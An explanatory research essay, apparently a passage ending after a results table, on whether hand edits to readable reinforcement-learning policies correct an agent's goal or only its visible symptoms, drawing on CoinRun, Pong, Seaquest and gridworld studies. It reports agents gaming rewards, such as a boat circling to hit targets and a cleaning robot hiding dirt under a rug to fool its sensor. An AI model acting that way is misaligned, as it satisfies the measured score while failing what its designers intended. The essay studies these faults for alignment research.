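# Do Expert Edits to Interpretable Policies Fix Goals or Only Symptoms?

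## What an edit changes and what it would mean to fix a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number, and training makes actions that lead to higher numbers more likely. Most such agents are neural networks, and people can't directly read from a network why it acts as it does. Researchers are therefore increasingly building agents that make each decision using named quantities and explicit rules. A person who finds a bad rule in such an agent can delete it or write a better one.

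The edit's effect is less clear. It may change what the agent pursues, or it may remove only the behaviour that somebody noticed. The agent could then reach the same wrong goal another way, or relearn the old behaviour once training resumes.

### Agents, rewards and readable policies

These agents are usually modelled with a Markov decision process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that returns a number for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are the buttons, and the reward is the score. The agent is trained to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, so the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.999, a reward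 of 10 that arrives after 200 steps counts for about 8.2.

A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is not one of the five parts. The designers set the task, including the reward, and training finds a policy for it. A person who wants different behaviour can therefore edit either the policy or the task, but further training affects the two kinds of edit differently.

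Readable policies come in several forms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a decision tree as a policy in which each branching point tests a feature of the state and each leaf gives an action. A program policy is a short piece of code, with conditions and loops over operations that a person can understand. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts, which are human-readable quantities such as the distance between two objects. All information must pass through this layer before the policy makes a decision.

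One agent can combine these forms. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that play Atari games. The agents first list the objects on the screen with their positions and sizes, then compute relations such as distance and speed, and then choose an action. A small neural network learns how to choose, and the researchers then distil the network by training a decision tree to imitate it. Their Pong agents turned out to follow the opponent's paddle, although a sensible player would follow the ball.

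### CoinRun

The best-known case of an agent with the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent earns reward only for taking the coin. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 steps.

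In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural-network agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

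How often such an agent collects the coin is a poor guide to its goal, because any agent that runs right will bump into many coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that a trained agent took the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that cycled at random through three rightward moves took it in 55.50%. (They scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.) Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible to a trained agent, and its average reward hardly changed. The coin therefore had almost no influence on where these agents went.

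When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of CoinRun's training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, and those agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region in training. The 2% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold outside CoinRun.

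These experiments are several years old and used small networks, so they provide little evidence about how often current agents go wrong. They remain useful because the intended goal and its substitute are both known, and after a single change to the level, pursuing one no longer means pursuing the other.

### Two faults that can look alike

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents received it only for reaching the coin. But they learned to pursue something that coincided with the coin only in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. The direction of the level's end, which the agents relied on, is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the intended goal in training and that the system uses instead.

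Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which excludes agents that simply break down. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a decision-tree agent in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and tests with the goal and the lava moved confirmed this. The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization, but the agent got stuck in those tests, which looks closer to a loss of capability under Shah and colleagues' definition. Reading the tree only helped identify the problem, and the remedy was new training on varied layouts.

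A misspecified reward is a different fault, in which the reward itself favors something other than what the designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines it as a reward that fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the course.

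Both agents fail to do what their designers intended, and an observer can easily confuse the two failures. Langosco and colleagues suggest telling them apart by checking the training reward while the agent misbehaves. The circling boat scores very well on it, while the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores badly. A system can have both faults at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, and then the check is less conclusive.

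The difference determines what happens after a policy is edited. Suppose an expert edits a CoinRun agent so that it heads for the coin, and training then continues on the original levels. Because the coin is at the end of every level, the edited agent takes the same route as the old one and collects the same 10 points. The reward therefore creates no pressure to reverse the edit.

Further training under a correct reward need not undo the edit, but nothing prevents that training from eroding it. If the edit makes the agent clumsier, training will recover the lost reward in whatever way is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect substitute goals to be easier to learn than intended ones, since they often depend on simpler features or come up more often in play.

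If the expert rewrites the boat's policy so that it follows the course, the agent's score falls, because circling earned more than any normal race could. Every later round of training on the same score then favours circling in the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles. Editing only the policy leaves that reward in place, so circling remains optimal.

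The strength of this pull depends on how much more the unwanted behaviour earns. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The reward came from a sensor that counted cells not showing dirt, so covering a patch with a rug raised it as much as vacuuming the patch. A hand-written policy that only covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor, and one that carried the dirt to the bin scored 23.9. Despite this small difference, the agent trained on this reward delivered no dirt to the bin, finishing with a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0. Covering a patch takes one action, while delivering dirt takes a sequence of actions that random exploration seldom completes.

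In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when the wrong goal can survive training in cases like CoinRun. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is not optimal for the true one. Suppose such levels make up a share α of training, and rewards are scaled so that the best possible total is 1 and the worst is 0. A policy that follows the substitute goal everywhere then loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the other levels. Real training only gets within some margin ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the wrong policy.

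As a remedy, they propose letting an adversary pick the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. For an agent that ignores the cheese or the coin, those are the distinguishing levels. They assume the reward is right in those levels but say that it may not be in practice. If the reward is wrong there too, more varied training only reinforces the wrong goal.

### Where an edit can land

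A person can intervene at five places. The table shows them for a hypothetical readable version of the CoinRun agent, whose concepts include the positions of the coin and the walls.

| Place | Example of an edit | What later training can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Input concepts | Delete the distance to the end wall | It cannot restore the concept, but it can shift to another that goes along with it |
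| Decision rules | Replace "if the way is clear, go right" with "if the coin is to the left, go left" | It can change the rule back, unless someone freezes it |
| Executed actions | Add a filter that overrides moves away from the coin | It cannot get round the filter, but the policy behind it may stay as it was |
| Reward | Add points for getting closer to the coin | It follows the new reward, along with any loophole in it |
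| Training loss | Add a charge for relying on position in the level | It can accept the charge wherever position is worth more |

The training loss is the quantity that training reduces. It includes the negative of the reward and any other terms the designers add.

A hard edit is a change that the model's structure enforces, so training cannot reverse it. Delfosse and colleagues let users make hard edits by removing object properties, relations between particular objects, or whole actions. A penalty edit encourages a change by adding a term to the training loss, which training can trade against accuracy or reward. A third kind of edit rewrites a rule but leaves it trainable. This changes where later training starts but does nothing to stop training from restoring the original rule.

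Osei's robot illustrates what the two kinds of edit are meant to achieve. Osei penalised the agent λ points each time it covered dirt, and another λ points if the episode ended with undelivered dirt on board. Covering a patch raises the sensor reward by 1, so with λ at 2 each cover reduces the agent's total reward by 1. With λ at 0.5, covering would still have increased it. The penalised agent stopped covering and delivered two of the four patches.

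The penalty alone does not explain the improvement, since Osei also filled half of every training batch with demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program overwrote those demonstrations as training went on, and true performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised agent. Osei also used only a single fixed layout.

A hard limit on penalised events supports a firmer claim. By the end of an episode, the robot has either delivered each patch it dealt with, covered it, or picked it up and abandoned it. Each outcome adds 1 to the sensor total. A delivery also adds 1 to the true total, while covering or abandoning a patch adds 1 to the count of penalised events. So under any policy, the sensor total equals the true total plus the number of penalised events. If the designers cap those events at K per episode, the true total can never fall more than K below the sensor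 total.

Deleting the cover action would come close to this by itself, because the robot carries one unit at a time and so could abandon at most one. Osei derived the guarantee but did not train an agent under a hard cap. The check on trained agents is also less reliable than the proof. Both agents start from the same layout and finish with a sensor score of 23, so their sensor gains should be equal, but the reported gains are 2 and 3.

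Even a perfect guarantee of this kind covers only what the limit blocks. A robot that never moves also satisfies the bound. A hard edit to the inputs can still allow substitution, in which the model relies instead on another feature correlated with the one removed.

### Three senses of "the goal"

Whether an edit has fixed the goal depends on what "goal" means. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use it to mean the reward function itself. That definition is convenient in a proof, but it doesn't suit this question, because under it no edit to a policy could ever change the goal, and the CoinRun agents would have had the right goal all along.

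Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far policies without an explicit planning component do this.

Evidence from CoinRun is discouraging for the hope of finding and correcting a goal inside a network. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second system to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over control to an expert. When this system received the raw screen, it called for help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the agent's internal state, it called for help 6.1% of the time with the coin present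 and 13.4% with it absent. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent did not represent the coin. If so, the network contained no representation of the coin that an editor could have used to redirect the agent toward it.

Langosco and colleagues' agents have two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The researchers also found that the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. When they made that wall permeable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. A search for this agent's goal would therefore have found one answer in the actor and a different one in the critic, neither of which was the coin.

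The remaining option is to define a goal by behaviour under changed conditions. Langosco and colleagues define a behavioural objective as the reward that an agent appears to optimise once conditions change, and Shah and colleagues' definition likewise requires no inner representation or desire. In this sense, a system's learned objective is what it pursues, judged by its choices when the intended goal and a stand-in for it call for different actions. This is the sense to use for judging edits, because it applies equally to a neural network, a ten-line program and a decision tree, which has conditions and actions but nowhere to store a purpose. Researchers can also measure it with the tests they already run.

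The behavioural sense would mean little if agents acted erratically outside their training conditions. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether they do, using 108 agents that had learned to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They put each agent in new mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. They used some of these choices to give every object a score, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairings. This suggests that small agents in toy mazes have fairly consistent preferences that nobody trained into them directly.

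### What counts as a fix

An edit usually begins with a separating test, a situation in which the shortcut and the intended goal require different actions. For example, someone moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. The edited system must first pass the test that prompted the edit. Passing is only weak evidence that the goal is fixed, because the editor knew about that failure and may have removed nothing else.

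The edited system should also pass other separating tests, because one test can rule out one stand-in and leave similar ones possible. Moving the coin showed that the agents were not after the coin, but it could not show whether they were heading right or heading for the wall. The test with a permeable wall settled that. An edited agent that now fetches displaced coins might be following the coin or whatever object looks out of place, and only a further change to the levels would distinguish the two.

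The last requirement is that the system still passes after more training. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object and then retrained them on another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that played no part in the new task. Where the two objects shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and the agents learned less about the new one. Brown and Young did not edit the agents, but a shortcut that still correlates with reward is a shared feature of this kind. If an edit leaves it available, the agent's preference for it may also persist through further training.

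It matters what the system trains on in that last test. Training on levels with scattered coins would teach a CoinRun agent to seek the coin even without the edit, so passing would be little evidence about the edit. A more informative test is to retrain the edited agent with the original reward on the original levels, where the shortcut works as well as before. Few studies of edited agents have done this.

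## Removing the opponent from a Pong agent's inputs

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a side scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The game ends when one side has 21 points, so an agent's final score, its own points minus its opponent's, lies between −21 and 21. Delfosse and colleagues stopped their agents from following the opposing paddle, which they call the enemy, by removing it from the agents' inputs. The reward was already correct, since agents receive it for winning points.

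### From the screen to a decision tree

The agents go by the name of SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, because information has to pass through two layers of named concepts in a row. The first layer lists the objects in each frame with their class, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. A vision model could produce this list, but the researchers used OCAtari, a tool that reads it almost without error from the game's memory. (When they added noise to the positions and dropped 5% of the detections, neural versions of the agents still learned comparable policies on every game but one.)

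The second layer computes relations such as distance and speed with fixed functions. People choose these functions, and training does not change them.

A small neural network then picks an action from the resulting numbers. It has two hidden layers of 64 units each and learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps. The researchers trained three copies per game, each from a different random seed, for 20 million frames. Finally, an algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which is easier to read but harder to train. The agent thus turns a state s into an action a = ρ(μ(ω(s))), where ω extracts the objects, μ computes the relations and ρ, the tree, picks the action.

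### How the fault came to light

In a poster about the work, Delfosse and colleagues show one of the tree's decisions in Pong. The agent moves up because of its vertical distance to the enemy's paddle, which the tree compares with a threshold of 8 pixels. The tree also tests the ball's height relative to the agent's paddle in several places. Reading the rules therefore gave reason to suspect that the agent relied on the enemy's paddle, but could not settle how much the ball mattered.

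The way the enemy moves makes the suspicion more plausible. The game's code makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the enemy and the ball every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship between two quantities is to a straight line, was 99.6%. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 99.5%. An agent that stays level with the enemy will therefore usually be close to level with the ball.

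The researchers suggest that the agents relied on the opponent rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. This may explain the behavior of agents that learn from pixels better than that of SCoBots, which got object positions from the game's memory.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem in agents trained on pixels. They picked out the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a good player. Such maps show that an object matters, but not what the network uses it for.

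To check their suspicion, the researchers used two altered versions of Pong from *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games. In NoEnemy, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In LazyEnemy, it stands still after returning the ball. Both the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots had trained on ordinary Pong. On NoEnemy, both fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game.

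LazyEnemy is arguably the cleaner test, because when an object vanishes, a network may fail simply because its inputs are unlike any it met in training. In LazyEnemy every object stays visible, and only the correlation disappears. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that a program keeps overwriting the enemy's height in the game's memory with its previous value while the ball travels towards the agent.

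Pixel-based PPO agents scored 18 on ordinary Pong and −15 on LazyEnemy. Four of five other neural algorithms also scored far below zero on LazyEnemy, while the fifth, IMPALA, only dropped from 9 to 6. People with 10 to 15 minutes of practice scored −15.2 on the original and −12.2 on LazyEnemy, so the altered game is probably no harder.

It is less clear that these agents had a wrong goal. *HackAtari* describes them as following the enemy instead of the ball, and treats this as goal misgeneralization. But Shah and colleagues' definition requires an agent to stay capable in the new situation, and an agent that loses nearly every point does not look capable. The agents may have used the enemy's paddle only to estimate the ball's height, in which case the fault was in how they located the ball rather than in what they pursued. We can't tell these explanations apart from scores alone. A record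 of whether the agent's paddle stays level with the motionless enemy in LazyEnemy would be better evidence.

### The edit and what came with it

Delfosse and colleagues made a hard edit by removing the enemy from the list of objects, then trained agents on the remaining inputs. They used the tree only to find the fault and did not edit it.

It matters that they removed the opponent entirely. They also describe removing only the vertical distance between the two paddles, but a network that still receives both positions could recover that distance by subtraction. Their experiments suggest that this happens easily. When they removed all relations and kept only the objects' properties, the neural versions of the agents did significantly worse on just one of nine games, while the decision trees did worse on six. Pruning a derived concept therefore does little to stop a network from using it if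 the network can still compute it from other inputs.

On ordinary Pong, the unedited agents scored 17.2 on average and the edited ones 17.5, with a spread of nearly 2 points in each case. Agents trained on pixels scored 16.4, and the human reference score is 14.6. The edit did not measurably lower the score, and no one could have discovered the fault from these scores. Delfosse and colleagues explain that an agent can win without seeing the opponent by returning steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

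They also report that the edited agents can play NoEnemy, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. NoEnemy only hides the opponent, which the edited agents never see anyway, so their inputs are the same as in the original game. The result confirms that the edit was in place, but any edited agent that plays ordinary Pong well will also play NoEnemy well, even if it still relies on other shortcuts.

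LazyEnemy would be only slightly harder for these agents. Because the opponent stays still, it could return the ball from different positions, but the agents would still not see the opponent.

According to their appendix, the researchers removed the opponent, colours, orientation, speed, straight-line distance, projected trajectories and the midpoint between objects from the Pong agent's inputs. They also removed two of the six actions. They kept positions, previous positions, distances along each axis and velocity.

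Delfosse and colleagues report no agent with only the enemy removed from its inputs. The comparison between Pong and NoEnemy still holds, because the two are the same game to any agent that cannot see the enemy. But removing other inputs as well may have helped the agent score 17.5, since Delfosse and colleagues say that irrelevant concepts can make training harder. With only the enemy removed, an agent might have needed longer to reach that score, or might not have reached it.

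### A reward for staying level with the ball

In a second remedy, Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent in the agent's inputs and added a reward that grows as the agent's paddle gets closer to the ball's height. They added it mainly to speed up learning, because an agent hardly ever scores early in training.

They estimate how rarely a beginner makes a winning shot. To get past the enemy, the ball usually has to come off one of the ends of the agent's paddle. The two ends together cover 6 of the 156 pixels where the ball can arrive, and the enemy still catches about 22% of these shots. The chance of a winning shot is therefore 6/156 × 0.78, or about 3%, so a beginner needs around 33 attempts. At about 60 steps per attempt, the first reward should take about 2,000 steps, close to the 2,230 they measured for an agent playing at random. With the extra reward, a beginner made a winning shot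 about every 820 steps.

The researchers add that agents trained this way did not rely on the enemy, but they give no figures. Figures would be useful because the enemy's height matches the ball's so closely that an agent could collect nearly all of the extra reward by following the enemy. The extra reward does slightly favour following the ball, since the enemy lags behind it, and it gives feedback at every step instead of only when someone scores. That may be enough in practice, but like a penalty edit, the extra reward makes the shortcut less rewarding without removing it.

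The extra reward also encourages behavior that the designers don't want for its own sake. An agent earns most of the reward by meeting the ball with the middle of the paddle, but shots from the middle are flat, and the enemy catches them easily. If the designers gave this reward too much weight, the agent might become better at returning the ball and worse at winning. Removing the enemy from the inputs avoids this risk because it doesn't change the reward.

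### What pruning leaves open

The most obvious remaining worry is that the agent could infer the ball's height from another object instead of the enemy, but Pong has few candidates. With the enemy gone, the only moving objects are the ball and the agent's own paddle, so no other object reveals the ball's height. This is probably a large part of why such a simple edit works. A busier game would contain more features that correlate with the one an expert removes.

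Later tests point to another weakness: agents can depend on where objects are on the screen. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the original games and tested them on altered ones without further training. Some agents received each object's position on the screen, and others received its position relative to the agent's own paddle. For each kind of input, the researchers tried a simple network and a transformer, a network that weighs the objects against one another. The table shows average Pong scores over five seeds. The last column gives scores with the whole picture shifted by a few pixels, which leaves the distances between objects unchanged.

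| Agent's inputs | Ordinary Pong | Enemy hidden | Picture shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positions, simple network | 18 | −19 | −9 |
| Screen positions, transformer | 18 | −20 | −15 |
| Relative positions, simple network | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Relative positions, transformer | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Raw pixels | 17 | 17 | −19 |

The last column matters for SCoBots because the edited agents still receive screen positions. Even the unedited tree has a rule that checks whether the agent's paddle is above or below a fixed height. The edited agents might fail when the picture shifts, although they might also rely on the relative distances they receive. Delfosse and colleagues do not report testing this. A failure would be a loss of skill rather than a sign of a wrong goal, but it would show that removing one bad input had not left the agent with a general ability to play Pong.

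All the agents in the table could see the enemy during training, but those given relative positions did not need it afterwards. Switching to relative positions may therefore remove the dependence on the enemy without any pruning. It is unclear why, since the unedited SCoBots also received their vertical distance to the ball and still used the enemy. They also received screen positions, which may explain why they used it.

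The pixel-based agents also kept their score when the enemy disappeared, which conflicts with Delfosse and colleagues' 2024 results. Derstroff and colleagues trained for 40 million frames instead of 20 million and used different software, and either difference could explain the conflict. Agents evidently don't always learn the shortcut, so anyone who claims to have removed it needs to show that unedited agents from the same training setup have it, as Delfosse and colleagues did.

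Blüml and colleagues tested object-based agents on a wider range of altered games. Some saw the screen as masks marking where the objects were. These agents scored 12 on LazyEnemy, against 18 or 19 on ordinary Pong. Their score fell far less than that of the pixel-based agents, even though they could still see the enemy, but they had trained for only a fifth as many frames, which makes the comparison less clean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) also reports that such inputs only partly reduce the Pong shortcut.

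SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the agents Blüml and colleagues tested, at about 20%. They lost less than 30% on 9 of 15 games. Blüml and colleagues do not say whether an expert had pruned these agents' concepts, so the result is evidence about the architecture more than about the edit. The researchers conclude that describing the screen as objects helps but is not enough.

*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes the same point about Pong. Turning the screen into objects and rules makes the correlation between the opponent and the ball easier for a person to notice, but does not break it. The paper proposes that agents instead learn a model of what causes what in the game, so that they can overcome such shortcuts without an expert.

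*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proposes fixing the problem through the learning method. In a modified Pong, its agent learned to track the ball instead of the opponent and to place its shots in the corners, where the opponent could not return them. However, the researchers had masked parts of the screen to hide misleading features, so people still decided some of what the agent should not see.

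*JAXtari* (2026) provides more altered games for testing a pruned agent further, including versions of Pong in which the enemy moves at random, one of the paddles sits further left or right, or movement has no acceleration. For an agent that can't see the enemy, the versions that change its own paddle or its movement should be the most informative, since they alter things it still relies on.

### Training after the edit

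The Pong edit holds up under training in the original game because the edited agents did all 20 million frames of their training there. The enemy's paddle tracked the ball as closely as ever, but the agents could not use this correlation. They also scored as well as the unedited agents, so the game's reward gives them no apparent incentive to use the shortcut.

Delfosse and colleagues compared agents trained with the enemy to agents trained without it, so the edited agents had no earlier preference to overcome. The experiment therefore does not show whether pruning can repair an agent that already has the habit. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first round of training through a second. Training a new Pong agent takes less than six hours on one computer, so starting again is the sensible choice. Starting again with a much larger model may be too expensive, in which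 case the expert would have to change the trained policy itself.

The protection also lasts only as long as the enemy stays out of the inputs, because nothing in the reward discourages an agent from following the enemy. If a later version of the system needs the enemy's position, for instance to aim shots away from it, the agent could learn the shortcut again.

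## Rewriting the rules of tree policies by hand

Delfosse and colleagues removed the Pong shortcut by training new agents. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues removed it by changing one test in a finished program, with no further training. They also corrected an agent for Seaquest, a submarine game whose reward conflicts with its stated aim. Both edits are tiny, but further training would probably affect them very differently.

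### From a network to a program

The INTERPRETER method starts with a neural network that already plays well and trains a small decision tree to imitate it. After the first round of play, the latest tree controls the game, and the researchers record which action the network would have chosen in each state. These recorded choices matter because the tree's mistakes lead it to states that the network seldom visits. Each round adds 10,000 steps of data, and the researchers fit a new tree to all the data so far. After ten rounds, they keep the tree that scores best and convert it into Python code, in which each branching point becomes an if-else statement.

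Each test compares a threshold with either one feature or the difference between two, such as the vertical distance between a paddle and the ball. Trees limited to single features scored far below the networks on the Atari games. When tests could also use differences, programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight games.

The differences don't have to make sense, however. One test in the Seaquest program subtracts an enemy submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. A person can see which action such a rule leads to and still have no idea what the rule is for.

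### One test in Pong

One of the Pong program's six tests uses the enemy's height. This test seems to apply mainly while the ball is on the enemy's side of the screen. The agent's paddle moves up if the enemy is on one side of a fixed height, and down otherwise. Three of the other five tests compare the heights of the agent's paddle and the ball.

The code gives some reason to doubt that this agent follows the enemy. The tests that apply when the ball is close show which action moves the paddle in which direction. If those actions have the same effect here, the test on the enemy's height sends the paddle towards the opposite end of the screen from the enemy. The program seems to use the enemy's height as a substitute for the ball's while the ball is far away, which is closer to a bad measurement than to a wrong goal.

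Kohler and colleagues replaced the enemy's height with the ball's in that one test. The edited program played ordinary Pong about as well as before, and its performance held up on LazyEnemy, where the opponent doesn't move. As with the pruned agents, LazyEnemy changes little for a program that ignores the enemy, so the code gives stronger evidence that the shortcut is gone. The program can compute only what its tests contain, and none of them now refers to the enemy, so the shortcut can't be hidden elsewhere in the program.

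The edited test still compares a height with a fixed position on the screen, so the program may also fail when the whole picture shifts.

### One added line in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among sharks, enemy submarines and divers. The manual tells players to "retrieve as many treasure-divers as you can", but according to Kohler and colleagues, the game rewards killing enemies and gives nothing for each diver saved. Both the network and the program fought sharks and did not bring the divers they collected to the surface. This is a misspecified reward, since the agents pursued what the game rewarded.

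The researchers added a rule at the top of the program to return the action UP whenever diver_0.x is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

Even with readable code, an expert needs to know exactly what each name measures, and the name diver_0 is ambiguous. Elsewhere, the program compares the height of a similarly named object, Diver_1, with a shark's, which suggests that Diver_1 is a diver still in the water. If diver_0 were also still in the water, the new rule would send the submarine up before it had collected anyone. But Kohler and colleagues describe the problem as one of collected divers, and the high rescue rate fits that description, so diver_0 probably stands for a diver on board.

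The reported percentage also measures only part of the manual's goal, because it counts saving one diver the same as saving ten. The new line changes what the agent does with a diver it happens to have on board, but doesn't make it look for divers. All the old rules remain below that line, so with no diver on board, the agent plays exactly as it did before, including how it pursues enemies.

### What further training would probably do

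Kohler and colleagues did not resume training after either edit, so its effects are a matter of inference. A simple model helps. Suppose a trainable version of the program follows the edited rule with probability p and the old rule otherwise, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and training adjusts θ. Let Q₁ be the future reward the agent can expect if it follows the edited rule, and Q₀ the future reward if it follows the old one. With the rest of the policy held fixed, the expected reward is pQ₁ + (1 − p)Q₀. Its slope with respect to θ is

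p(1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀).

Training therefore strengthens the edit if Q₁ is larger and weakens it if Q₀ is larger.

In Pong, the enemy and the ball are almost always at nearly the same height, so the two rules almost always choose the same action. Q₁ − Q₀ is therefore close to zero, which fits the nearly unchanged score. Further training would not strongly favor either the old test or the new one.

In Seaquest, Q₁ − Q₀ is probably negative, because going to the surface takes time away from shooting. But the submarine refills its limited oxygen supply there, so some trips may gain at least as much reward as they lose. Training would probably keep those trips and drop the rest. The edited program's game score would be a better guide to which trips survive training than its rescue rate.

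The slope is also zero when p is exactly 1, because an agent that always follows a rule never finds out what the alternative would earn. If the diver line stays a fixed if-statement, this kind of training can't weaken it, but it could still change the rules below it. If carrying a diver forces the agent to give up points, training could change those rules so that the agent avoids divers, and the line would then never apply.

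The edits changed only the programs, so distilling the network again could lose them. The Seaquest network doesn't bring divers to the surface, so a new tree that imitates it would lack the rescue rule. In Pong the result is harder to predict. The algorithm picks the test that best reproduces the network's actions, and the two heights are so closely correlated that small differences in the data could decide which one it uses. For the same reason, the enemy's appearance in the original program doesn't prove that the network relied on the enemy. An expert who wants either edit to last would have to check each new program and repeat the edit where necessary, or train the network to imitate the edited program.

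### Retraining on varied levels

DistShift, the small grid from the first section where a tree agent never learned to look for its goal, appears in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024). The paper's method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of distilling it from a neural network. A tree's yes-or-no tests provide no useful gradient for training, so SYMPOL uses the hard tests to choose actions and treats them as smooth curves when it computes updates.

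With SYMPOL, the tree that a person reads is the policy that training produced, whereas a distilled tree can differ greatly from the trained policy. Marton and colleagues compared the reward of each trained policy with that of its readable version, using Cohen's d, which measures a gap in standard deviations. The gap was about 3.4 for distilled trees of depth five and close to zero for SYMPOL.

With the goal in its usual corner, SYMPOL's reward was 0.939 and a neural network's was 0.951. Neither score showed a problem, but one was visible in SYMPOL's tree, which had rules for keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and for not stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the tree agent got stuck, and so did agents whose policies nobody could read.

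After Marton and colleagues retrained the agent on random layouts, its tree had rules for recognising the goal and walking into it, and the agent solved the randomised grids.

A hand edit would have been harder here than in Pong, where the program already used the right quantity in other tests and the expert only had to substitute it. The agent's tests cover only a three-by-three patch of the grid, so a rule for stepping onto a nearby goal would not help if the agent got stuck before it could see the goal. The expert would have had to write a way of searching for it. Varying the levels also makes the reward support the correction, because an agent that ignores the goal now loses reward. The readable tree still helped by showing the researchers what to vary.

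### Rules enforced on an unchanged network

An expert can also enforce better rules while a trained policy runs, without changing the policy itself. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LEGIBLE. LEGIBLE first extracts rules that describe what a network usually does, for example that Pac-Man doesn't try to go north when there is a wall to the north. The expert then specifies symmetries of the game, which LEGIBLE uses to extend each rule, in this case to walls in the other three directions.

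A monitor applies the extended rules during play. If the rules prescribe exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the monitor blocks any actions that the rules forbid, and the agent takes the remaining action to which the network assigns the highest value. Tappler and colleagues tested each set of related rules separately and kept those that significantly raised the reward. They then combined the sets one at a time, as long as the reward kept rising. The table shows average rewards in four of their eleven environments, two from Pac-Man and two from a driving simulator.

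| Environment | Original network | Trained twice as long | Original network with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small level | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 |
| Pac-Man, original level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Fast highway | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

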